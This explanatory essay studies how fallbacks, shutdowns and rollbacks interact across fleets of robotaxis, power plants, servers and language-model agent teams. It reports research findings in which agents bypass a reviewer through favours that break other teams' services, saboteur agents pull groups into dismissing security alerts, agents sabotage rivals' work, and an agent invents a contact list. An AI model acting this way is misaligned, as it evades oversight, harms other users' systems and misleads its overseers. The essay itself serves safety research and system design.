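On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped on the roads in Wuhan, China, a police officer said in a video cited by The Express Tribune (2026). The police blamed a "system failure". The taxis' connection seems to have failed, unlike in San Francisco, where the cars could wait for advice because they were still connected.

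Apollo Go operates more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, and some of those that stopped were on an expressway. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries. Passengers could open the doors, but some were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead.

The column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, attributes the stop to lost communication between the cars and Baidu's servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule in each car to stop where it was. Several drivers could not avoid the stationary cars and hit them from behind. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours because neither the emergency button nor the screen in the car brought help, and the police eventually came.

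The column is not an official finding. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published the cause in September. The article also quotes a passenger who was told by customer service that there was a network fault, which fits the column's explanation.

If the explanation is right, the rule protected each passenger from a car that could no longer get help. The rule is reasonable when one car has a fault, because other traffic can go around it and a technician can come. But 100 stopped cars obstructed roads in many places, and customer service had to deal with all the passengers at once. On an expressway, stopping in a lane is dangerous even when only one car does it.

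Waymo's new method of sending instructions to the whole fleet would not have helped here, because the cars could not have received them. The instructions for this failure must already be in the car. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June 2026, requires the driving system to find a reasonable course of action by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. On an expressway, this might mean continuing to the next exit or hard shoulder.

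Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan after the incident. China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and resumed in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). In August the cars returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts, where traffic is lighter.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A power station also has a fallback. If the voltage on the grid rises too high, the station disconnects to protect its equipment. On 28 April 2025, many power stations in Spain did this within seconds of one another, and more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity. It was the first blackout of its kind in Europe, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary of the official investigation published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

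Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines supply reactive power, so the voltage tends to rise when they carry little current.

Many of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power would absorb only 10 if it reduced its output to 50 megawatts, whatever the voltage, and none if it disconnected. When a plant disconnects, the voltage rises for all the plants that remain.

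In the half hour before the blackout, grid operators dealt with repeated swings in voltage and power flows. They reduced exports and reconnected lines, which stopped the swings but also raised the voltage. When the swings pushed voltage low, they had disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. Staff had to reconnect these manually, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

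The rest took less than a minute and a half, according to the investigation's findings in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
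| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

A simple model shows how quickly such a cascade can grow. Suppose that every megawatt lost raises the voltage enough to disconnect a further $r$ megawatts. If $r$ is less than 1, an initial loss of $L$ megawatts leads to a total of

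$$L(1 + r + r^2 + \cdots) = \frac{L}{1-r}.$$

With a first loss of 355 megawatts, the total loss is 710 megawatts if $r$ is 0.5 and 3,550 if $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ is 1 or more, the losses continue until no plants are left to disconnect. The real losses grew from 355 to 727 to 928 megawatts, which is consistent with $r$ above 1, although other causes were also pushing the voltage up.

$r$ depends largely on how close the plants are to disconnecting. Spain's rules allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, while plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. A plant could disconnect almost as soon as the voltage passed the grid's permitted limit. Some plants disconnected even earlier because they were set to do so below the required voltage, and some disconnected instantly, with no delay to let a brief rise pass.

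Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and data from two manufacturers linked this to rises in voltage on the main grid. Operators could not see or control most of these systems, so they could not know how much generation they would lose as the voltage rose.

The grid had another fallback, which automatically cut off groups of customers when the frequency fell. It worked as designed, but its designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers reduces demand, which helps with a shortage but doesn't lower a voltage that is too high. By the time the frequency fell, the cascade was well under way.

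The investigators recommended changes that use available technology. Plants should adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, and shunt reactors should switch on automatically. Grid operators should check each plant's protection settings, and small solar systems should be able to stay connected through brief surges. Spain should keep its main grid within the usual European limit of 420 kilovolts. If the disconnection thresholds stayed the same, they would then be 15 to 20 kilovolts above the limit instead of 0 to 5.

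These recommendations leave each plant able to protect itself, but make it less likely that many will need to do so at once. They are also voluntary. For many years, Spain had required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that capability, according to slides by EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute. The grid operator planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025.

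### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services rents out computers on which many companies run their websites and apps. On 19 and 20 October 2025, it had a long outage at its data centres in northern Virginia. According to Amazon's public summary, a fault in the software that manages network addresses left a major database service, DynamoDB, without a usable address. Engineers restored the database in under three hours, but other services took most of the following day to recover.

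Part of the delay came from a queue in the system that manages physical servers. This system keeps a lease on each server, a temporary record that the server is available for customers' programs. While the database was unreachable, the system could not renew the leases, and many expired. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all at once. Each renewal took so long that it timed out before finishing and went back into the queue.

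The same thing would happen with driverless cars if each request expired after 10 minutes but the wait was 30 minutes. The assistants would work at full speed without helping any car. Amazon's engineers broke the cycle by limiting new work and restarting parts of the management system, which cleared their queues.

Health checks then removed working capacity. A load balancer shares incoming requests among many servers and regularly tests whether each one responds. If a server fails the test, the load balancer sends its requests to the other servers instead, so that customers don't reach a broken server.

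That morning, new servers came into use before the network had finished setting up their connections. Some failed the test although they were working, then passed a later test, returned to service and failed again. The repeated changes overloaded the testing system and delayed its results. The delays triggered a larger fallback, which took capacity in whole groups of data centres out of service and left some applications without enough servers for their traffic.

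Amazon's engineers solved this by turning off the automatic removal, which brought all available healthy servers back into use. Like a trading halt on a stock exchange, this suspended automatic reactions that were making one another worse. The engineers turned automatic removal back on about four and a half hours later, once the rest of the system had recovered.

Amazon said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and 600 arrive each second. If the load balancer removes three servers, the other seven handle about 86 requests each. If it removes five, the other five receive 120 each, more than they can handle. They may then respond too slowly to pass their health checks, and the load balancer would remove them as well.

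A limit of three removals prevents this, even if five servers really are broken. Two broken servers then stay in use and fail to answer about 171 of the 600 requests each second, while the five working servers answer the other 429. Without the limit, the checks could have taken the whole service down even if they were right about every broken server.

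## Do AI agents that work in groups act alike, and does correcting one depend on the others?

Servers and driverless cars follow fallback rules that engineers wrote in advance. An agent built on a language model has more freedom because the model itself often decides when to stop. It can refuse a task, pause, ask a person, hand over to another model, or try again differently. These choices can be hard to predict. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers using one of the company's models, covers refusals, approvals, caution that builds up, and turns that end before the work is done.

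Developers can also impose a fallback from outside. Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, the chat then stays with Opus 4.8 until the user starts a new one. This is a latched system, in Hobbs and colleagues' terms, but nobody has certified Opus 4.8 the way engineers certify a baseline controller.

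### What software agents lack

A safety filter for two cars can use the gap between them to measure how close they are to danger, but there is no agreed equivalent for two agents editing the same software. The number of changed lines is a poor measure, because a single line can break a program that another team relies on, while a thousand new lines may affect nobody. Engineers can predict a car's braking path from its speed and brakes, but they have no comparable model of what an agent will do next or how its commands will affect every system connected to it.

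No action is always safe. An agent that pauses halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. If an agent refuses a task, a less careful one may take it on. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that 186 of 456 recorded runs with communication failures involved an agent that contributed little or nothing, for example by abstaining. Abstaining may be the cautious choice for one agent, but it can leave the team without an answer.

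Asking a person is safer, but models differ greatly in when they do it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how sure a model has to be before it acts instead of asking. This threshold differed by 25 percentage points between a small and a large model of the Qwen3.5 family, and by 38 points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. Suppose 100 agents run on the same model and face similar cases, and each is 70% sure of its answer. With a threshold of 65%, none of them asks for help, but all 100 would ask if a new version of the model raised the threshold to 75%.

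That example is an inference, because the tests covered individual decisions, not groups. The models made nearly optimal decisions when they were told how harmful a mistake would be and how burdensome a question would be, and were given longer to reason. In a group, however, the burden of a question depends on how many others are asking, as Waymo found in San Francisco.

### A team of 1,000 agents

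*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic set 1,000 agents to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent was the lead and was told to divide up the work, and the other 999 were helpers. They received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from an earlier proof, but no advice on how to organise themselves. They finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them.

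Each agent worked in its own sandboxed virtual machine with no internet access. The agents shared a code repository and used a common database to claim tasks and leave notes. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

The classifier is a form of runtime assurance, but a check on one command can easily miss a conflict with what another agent is about to do. Separate sandboxes make such conflicts rarer. When Anthropic had agents share one machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Agents that were working normally had to stop too.

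A mathematical proof suits this arrangement because it splits into parts that a computer can check one by one. In other projects, the parts depend more on each other. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 agents wrote a computer game together. Agents running two older models often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

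Ordinary users can run smaller teams in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a lead agent assigns tasks and the agents message one another. Anthropic's documentation lists known limitations in how these teams coordinate tasks and shut down.

### What happens when agents make the same choice

Agents with the same model and similar instructions often make similar choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 had at least a 35% chance of sharing a branch name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run the same model.

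Even modest similarity has a large effect on a shared resource. Suppose $N$ agents each act with probability $p$, and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of the number that act is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}.$$

Suppose 100 agents each ask for help half the time, and the staff can answer 60 requests at once. On average, 50 agents ask at the same time. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation is 5, and requests exceed the staff's capacity about 2% of the time. If each pair of agents has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 23, and requests exceed capacity roughly a third of the time.

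Making the group larger does little to reduce the variation when agents are correlated. With 1,000 independent agents, the standard deviation falls to 1.6% of the group, so a manager can plan for the average, but with a correlation of 0.2 between agents it stays at 22%.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested how well language models share a limited resource. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request one unit. They could not communicate, but they knew the capacity and the total number of requests in each of the last 5 to 10 rounds. An agent gained a point if it made a request and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back and there was not. Otherwise it lost a point.

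When four agents shared a resource with capacity for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31.25%. These models are now well out of date. The runs also differed in ways other than model size, such as the personalities the agents were told to adopt, so they are weak evidence that more capable models do worse.

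The personalities mattered a great deal. In groups of three with a capacity of one, all three agents had the same instructions:

| Agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Told to be cautious | 25% |
| Making requests at random, one time in three | 26% |
| Tossing coins | 50% |
| Told to do the opposite of the others | 70% |
| Told that patterns repeat | 81% |
| Told to be optimistic | 89% |

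Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents that reason alike making their requests in the same rounds, but their measurements do not establish this. In the groups told to adopt one personality, the typical correlation between two agents works out to only about 0.06 to 0.14, no higher than for the coin-tossers. A shared bias toward making requests would explain the overloads just as well. Three independent agents that each make a request 80% of the time will overload a capacity of one in about 90% of rounds.

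The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If agents make requests at the same time, random delays will spread the requests out, but if they all ask too often, delays will not help and the agents have to ask less. Mori and Johnson suggest a method that addresses both problems, in which the model sets how often to ask and a random number determines whether it asks in each case.

Agents that simply hold back can go a long time without the resource. About a quarter of the agents requested it only a fifth of the time, and their longest spells without it averaged 73.5 rounds.

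Retrying can be worse than holding back. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. Any one agent improves its chances by asking more often, but together they flooded the system. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

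Agents that choose at the same moment can also deadlock. *DPBench* (2026) uses a classic puzzle in which five agents sit in a ring and each needs two items that it shares with its neighbours. If every agent takes one item at once, none of them can get a second. Without communication, groups running Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55% and GPT-5.2 in 25%. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13%, too close to GPT-5.2's rate to distinguish the two. When the agents took turns, neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini deadlocked.

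### Favours that bypass the reviewer

Agents that do different things can also defeat a safeguard together. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, put two agents in one code repository, each with its own task and files. Software prevented them from editing each other's files. An agent that needed a change to the other's file had to ask a reviewer, who would approve only changes that did not harm other teams. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer was unavailable for the remaining ten.

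Under these rules, an agent that cannot reach the reviewer has to leave the change unmade, but the file's owner often made it as a favour. This broke no access rule, and the agents had no instruction or reward for helping each other. Owners running GPT-6-Luna did favours in about 70% of tasks and those running Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 29%, with DeepSeek and Gemini models in between. Explicit refusals were under 4% for every model.

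In some tasks, the obvious change would break another team's service, but there was always a safe alternative. Across the four models, 43.7% of the favours in these tasks broke the other team's service. Claude's favours almost never caused harm.

The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour in GPT-6-Luna, with 20 runs of each version:

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours in risky tasks |
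|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86% | 45% |
| Agents told to request changes only from the reviewer | 61% | 44% |
| No shared message channel | 20% | 33% |
| Agents told to edit only what their own task requires | 0% | – |

Under the rule about requests, agents that needed changes stopped asking owners directly. But the owners still saw the messages to the reviewer in the shared channel and volunteered, so correcting only the agents that needed changes removed less than a third of the favours. Without the channel, owners no longer volunteered, and the remaining favours all followed a direct request.

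Only the rule that restricted the helpers ended favours completely. It also kept all the agents that needed changes from finishing their tasks. That is the right result if review matters more than the task, but if the reviewer were away for long, all work that crosses from one agent's files to another's would stop.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried to make favours safer instead of preventing them. After each task, the agents received an automatic report of which code had broken another team's tests. In a set of risky tasks, the share of favours that were harmful fell from 44% to 21%, while the share of tasks with favours rose from 77.5% to 87%.

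They also propose a rule that would allow a favour only if a check shows beforehand that it harms nobody else. They prove that the rule is safe if the check is reliable, but did not test it. The check covers one change at a time, so it has to run again if anything else changes before the approved change is made. Suppose a program stops any job that takes longer than 60 seconds, and its jobs take 20. One agent wants to lower the limit to 30 seconds, and another wants to add a step that makes each job take 40. Both changes pass the check separately, but if both go ahead, every job fails. Drones using MADER have the same problem when two check their trajectories before either receives the other's message.

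### How a group picks up a bad habit and loses it

Agents that see one another's choices may also start to copy them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports 13 experiments in which agents assessed songs and could be influenced by the songs' popularity. Groups running a single model were generally more influenced by popularity than people had been in an earlier experiment, and corrected themselves less consistently. The comparison is rough, partly because the agents read lyrics while the people listened to music.

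In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) studied whether a few agents can pull a whole group towards a bad habit. Twelve agents running Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, repeatedly judged the same computer-security alert. They could dismiss it or escalate it, which kept it open for a person to review. The agents met in random pairs, remembered their last five encounters, and were told they would earn points for matching their partner's choice.

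After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced up to six of the agents with saboteurs that always chose to dismiss. They counted a group as captured when at least three quarters of the honest agents chose to dismiss for three rounds in a row. With six saboteurs, all eight groups in one set of runs were captured within 60 rounds.

This alert was a borderline case with no clearly correct answer. Honest agents resisted the saboteurs far better in another test, where a clear written rule prohibited dismissal because a required record was missing. They chose to dismiss less than 5% of the time, even with six saboteurs arguing for it, and no group reached capture.

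The researchers tried three ways of correcting captured groups, with four groups for each:

| What they did with the six saboteurs | Groups that left capture | Groups that relapsed | Groups that ended near their original dismissal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced them with fresh honest agents | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Made them honest, with memories from the captured group | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Removed them | 4 | 4 | 1 |

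All the groups left capture within nine rounds, but those whose saboteurs were removed and not replaced relapsed 48 to 56 rounds after the removal. This is possibly because six agents that meet only each other fluctuate more than twelve do, but four groups are too few to tell. Even without saboteurs, honest agents dismissed this alert about 53% of the time, and one of eight such groups crossed the threshold by itself. In a repeat of the replacement test with eight groups, only four ended near their original rate, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

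The groups could recover because the habit did not sustain itself. In the model that Magistrali and Shani fitted to groups without saboteurs, when the dismissal rate rises by 10 percentage points, the agents respond with a rise of about 5, so the excess dies away. This corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.5 in the simple model of the Spanish blackout. With an $r$ above 1, the habit could outlast the agents that started it. The fitted curve allows an $r$ of at most 0.90, but the margin of error extends just past 1.

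In all these tests, the researchers dealt with every saboteur at once. Correcting only some would probably help in proportion to the number corrected, because honest agents dismissed the alert 53% of the time with no saboteurs, 61% with three and 69% with six. Resetting an honest agent while the saboteurs stayed would probably achieve little, because each agent had about two encounters per round and a cleared memory would refill with the group's current choices in about three rounds.

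Letting agents read one another's reasons had mixed effects. In a test with three saboteurs and a similar alert, dismissals rose by 21 percentage points when honest agents' reasons were hidden but did not rise when those reasons were visible. In a test with six saboteurs, visible reasons reduced the rise from 14 points to 3. But visible reasons also increased dismissals in groups without saboteurs, from 56% to 62%, so the agents started closer to capture and reached it slightly sooner on average.

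### When agents stand down

Few experiments look directly at what happens when agents in a group stop or ask for help. In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. They soon began to sabotage one another, for example by running programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

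Whether standing down helps depends on how many agents do it. If only one of the three stands down, the other two keep fighting. If two stand down, the third can finish the job, but if all three do, nobody finishes it. If each agent decides once, independently, and stands down with probability $p$, the probability that exactly two stand down is $3p^2(1-p)$, which is at most about 44%. If the agents share a model and always make the same choice, that probability is zero. Real agents can do better because they can watch one another and change their decisions, as Mythos 5 did.

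*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing how fallbacks work when other agents are present. Agents had to repair software that could not pass its tests unless they altered a protected file, so the proper response was to stop or report the problem. Zhang varied what the agents learned about how other agents had behaved, and also studied groups of three that shared a message board. Peer behavior had little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, but messages that seemed to come from someone in authority did affect it. Claude Fable 5.1 was more sensitive to where a message came from and what the task allowed. A fallback that works when an agent is alone may therefore fail after the agent reads a message, and the kind of message that matters differs between models.

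In both studies, the agents themselves decided when to stop. No published experiment appears to trigger the fallbacks of several language-model agents together and compare the damage with triggering each one alone. The existing results also don't measure how often agents that share a model ask for help at the same moment. Researchers could use Choudhury and colleagues' repository to compare the damage, by pausing one agent, the other, or both in the middle of a change and counting how many services break in each case.

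## How can one AI agent be stopped or undone without harming the rest?

An operator can halt a language-model agent by simply not running the model any further, but the effects of the agent's earlier actions remain. The agent may have started other agents, reserved a file that others need, or left a task half finished. Other agents may have built on its results.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

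Large tasks often go to an orchestrator, an agent that starts sub-agents and gives each part of the work. If someone terminates only the orchestrator, its sub-agents can keep running with nobody watching or governing them, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department. The framework lists three controls for this problem.

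In a recursive shutdown, an orchestrator that shuts down signals its sub-agents to do the same, and they signal theirs. If the orchestrator started five sub-agents and each of those started five more, it has 30 descendants, and the person stopping it may not know they exist. If the sub-agents stop first, the orchestrator may treat this as a failure and start replacements, so it should be blocked from starting agents before the signal goes out.

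The signal also reaches sub-agents that are working properly, and may stop one halfway through moving a database. A gentler version lets each sub-agent finish or reverse its current step before it stops. This works for an ordinary cancellation, but it gives a harmful agent time to do more harm.

An orchestrator that crashes may never send the signal. Time limits cover this case, because each sub-agent shuts itself down after a set period. With a one-hour limit, an orphaned sub-agent can still run for up to an hour, while a healthy one that needs 70 minutes stops 10 minutes before it would finish. The limit could be much shorter if the orchestrator kept renewing it. But if the orchestrator then lost contact for a few minutes, its sub-agents would all stop, much as Amazon's server leases expired together during the database outage.

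The third control is a cap on the number of sub-agents, the rate at which they call other services, and the resources they use. A cap does not stop an orphan, but it limits the damage. But orphans count toward the cap, so if they fill 40 of 50 places, a replacement team gets only ten. A cap on calls can also cut an agent off when it needs to cancel an order or release a file, so it makes sense to reserve some capacity for cleanup.

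A lock reserves a file or record so that only one agent can change it, and a halted agent cannot release the locks it holds. Even without a halt, waits for locks are long. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that database programs hold locks for milliseconds, but an agent may spend minutes reasoning, and under the classic rules it keeps its locks until the whole task is done.

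When a lock expires, it frees the file but may expose a half-finished change. If the operator only paused the agent, it may also resume and overwrite work another agent has done since. To prevent such overwrites, the shared system can number its locks and reject any change made under an old number. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, a service that checks each proposed change just before it is applied and rejects it if it is out of date.

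### The domino effect

Undoing an agent's work usually means rolling the agent back to a checkpoint, an earlier saved state. When agents exchange messages, one rollback can force another. In 1975 a group at Newcastle University named this the domino effect. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) defines it as a single error that makes several interacting processes lose all ability to recover, because they did not coordinate their recovery.

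Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that if the sender of a message rolls back to before it sent the message, the receiver must roll back to before the message arrived. Otherwise, the receiver's state would include a message that nobody had sent. If only the receiver rolls back, the message counts as sent but not yet delivered, and the system can deliver it again.

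Suppose three agents run a shop. The ordering agent passes each order to the payment agent, which charges the customer and tells the shipping agent. The shipping agent sends the parcel and gives the tracking number to the ordering agent, which emails it to the customer. If the payment agent charges the wrong card and someone undoes the charge, that also removes the reason for the parcel, the tracking number and the email. The order stands, because it came before the payment.

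Checkpoints can spread the damage much further. Suppose each agent saves its state just before it acts, which sounds prudent, and the shop handles three orders one after another. Rolling back the payment for the third order sets off this sequence:

| Agent that rolls back | State it returns to | Message that it has now never sent |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Just before charging for order 3 | "Order 3 is paid" |
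| Shipping | Just before shipping order 2 | "Order 2 has shipped" |
| Ordering | Just before passing on order 2 | "Please charge for order 2" |
| Payment | Just before charging for order 1 | "Order 1 is paid" |
| Shipping | The start | "Order 1 has shipped" |
| Ordering | Just before passing on order 1 | "Please charge for order 1" |
| Payment | The start | None |

The shipping agent has to go back to order 2, its last checkpoint before it heard about the third payment. The same thing happens at every later step. One wrong charge therefore erases the agents' records of all three orders, although nothing was wrong with the first two and the parcels are still on their way. With a hundred orders, the agents would still have to go back to the start.

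If all three agents had instead saved their states after each completed order, they could have returned to the end of order 2 and lost only order 3. Elnozahy and colleagues call the latest consistent set of checkpoints the recovery line.

### Snapshots of a system that keeps moving

A busy shop has no pause between orders when every agent can save its state. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives a way to record a consistent state while the programs keep working. It illustrates the difficulty with two programs that pass a single token back and forth. If the first program saves its state while it holds the token, and the rest of the system saves after the token is sent, the combined record contains two tokens. If the rest of the system saves before the token is sent and the first program saves after, the record contains none. If the token were a $500 payment, restoring the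 first record would create an extra $500.

Their method uses a marker, a special message that has no effect on the programs' normal work:

1. Any program can begin by saving its own state. It then sends a marker to every program it can write to, before sending them anything else.
2. A program that receives its first marker saves its own state at once and sends out markers in the same way. It records that no messages were in transit from the program whose marker it has just received.
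3. For each of the other programs that write to it, it records the messages that arrive after it saved its state and before that program's marker.

Any message that a program sends after saving its state arrives behind the marker, so the receiver has already saved its own state by then. The snapshot therefore never shows a message as received but not sent. The proof depends on all of each sender's messages arriving in the order they were sent.

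Language-model agents can also influence one another without sending messages. Reid and colleagues describe four agents organising an event in mid-2025. One of them, running OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When it told another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name in a shared folder. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for the list.

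A snapshot of the four agents and their messages would have missed the file, and rolling back the o3 agent would not have removed it. Shared folders, databases and message boards therefore need their own checkpoints, synchronized with those of the agents.

### Steps that can only be compensated

Even a perfect snapshot covers only what the system controls. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has dispensed. Similarly, the shop can correct an email or arrange for a parcel to be returned, but the customer may already have acted on the email, and the parcel will be away for days. A system should therefore release such output only once a rollback past that point has been ruled out. For example, the shop could hold the email until the payment has cleared.

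For steps that have already taken effect, the standard remedy is the saga. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed it in *Sagas* for long database transactions, which hold on to resources and delay shorter ones. A saga splits the long transaction into steps that each finish separately, and other transactions can run in between. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating action $C_i$. If the fourth step fails, the full sequence is

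$$T_1,\; T_2,\; T_3,\; C_3,\; C_2,\; C_1.$$

For an order in the shop, the system would recall the parcel, refund the payment, then cancel the order. It undoes the steps in reverse because later steps depend on earlier ones. If it cancelled the order first, it might delete the address it needs for the return. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) uses the same reverse order for language-model agents, but only as a last resort. It first retries the failed action if the error looks temporary, then prompts the model for an alternative.

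Unlike a rollback to a snapshot, a saga lets other agents see and use each step's result before the saga has finished. For example, the shipping agent may send the parcel a second before the refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's actions may therefore require coordination with what the others have done in the meantime. The architecture also sorts actions beforehand by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for those it can't compensate for at all.

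### Transactions for language-model agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of language-model agents. It keeps a record, outside the models, of every action, how to compensate for it, and which other actions depend on it. If a flight booking fails, the record shows which hotel and train bookings to cancel.

Their tests, from March 2025, are worked examples on four planning problems, with no overall success rate. In one, an accident at 1 pm tripled driving times around an airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver set off for the airport after 1 pm, although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the earlier plan. That model is long out of date, but the example shows why the record should not depend on the model's memory, since an agent cannot reliably undo an action if it has lost track of whether it happened.

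Later systems combine the two remedies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Planarian, which restores local files from a snapshot and runs compensating actions for changes on remote systems. This works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them if a severity measure shows that a repair has made things worse. *POLAR* (2026) objects that people can check such a recovery path only after the actions have run, when it may be too late to find that one of them cannot be reversed.

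Most work on agents with lasting memory includes no way to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included methods for undoing outside effects such as payments.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that restoring an agent can itself do harm. Suppose an agent pays someone $500 and attaches a unique reference number so that the bank can recognise and ignore a repeated request. The agent then crashes, and its software restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent pays again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a second payment.

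In tests with a simulated bank, this happened in all ten trials where the software restored the agent and in none of the ten where it did not. The tests used a single small model, but the cause is general. Older recovery methods replay a program's inputs and work only if the program makes identical requests, while a language model often words or numbers a request differently the second time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives three conditions, any one of which makes a retry safe: evidence that the first attempt did not go through, an action that is harmless to repeat, or a receiver that can detect duplicates. The bank appeared to meet the last condition, but it missed the duplicate because the repeated request had a new number.

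Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found that none ensured an action happens only once. Users of one, the programming tool Cursor, had reported that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. The researchers propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. When a restored agent makes a request, a second model compares it with the log. If the intent is the same, the agent gets the earlier result and the action isn't repeated. If the intent differs, for example because the recipient has changed, the system blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. The researchers had not yet built this system, and the second model could misjudge a request.

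### Repairing only what depended on the mistake

Lyu and colleagues recorded a case in which one agent corrected a fault but missed a copy of it. The agent was replacing a faulty software version in three services on a group of servers, while another agent was preparing a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the service's version 4.5 seconds into the run and created its copy 1.6 seconds later. The first agent had listed the services to repair before the copy existed, and it finished the repairs at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version.

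*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that when a system detects conflicting changes, it must invalidate them and every decision that agents derived from them. Agents can then revise those decisions instead of rolling everything back.

CoAgent, a system by Lyu and colleagues, fixes an order of priority among the agents at the start and lets them all run without locks. Before each change, it registers a way to reverse it. If a change affects something that another agent has read, CoAgent notifies that agent, which judges whether its plan still holds and redoes only the parts that relied on the old information. CoAgent itself reverses and reapplies changes that happened in the wrong order.

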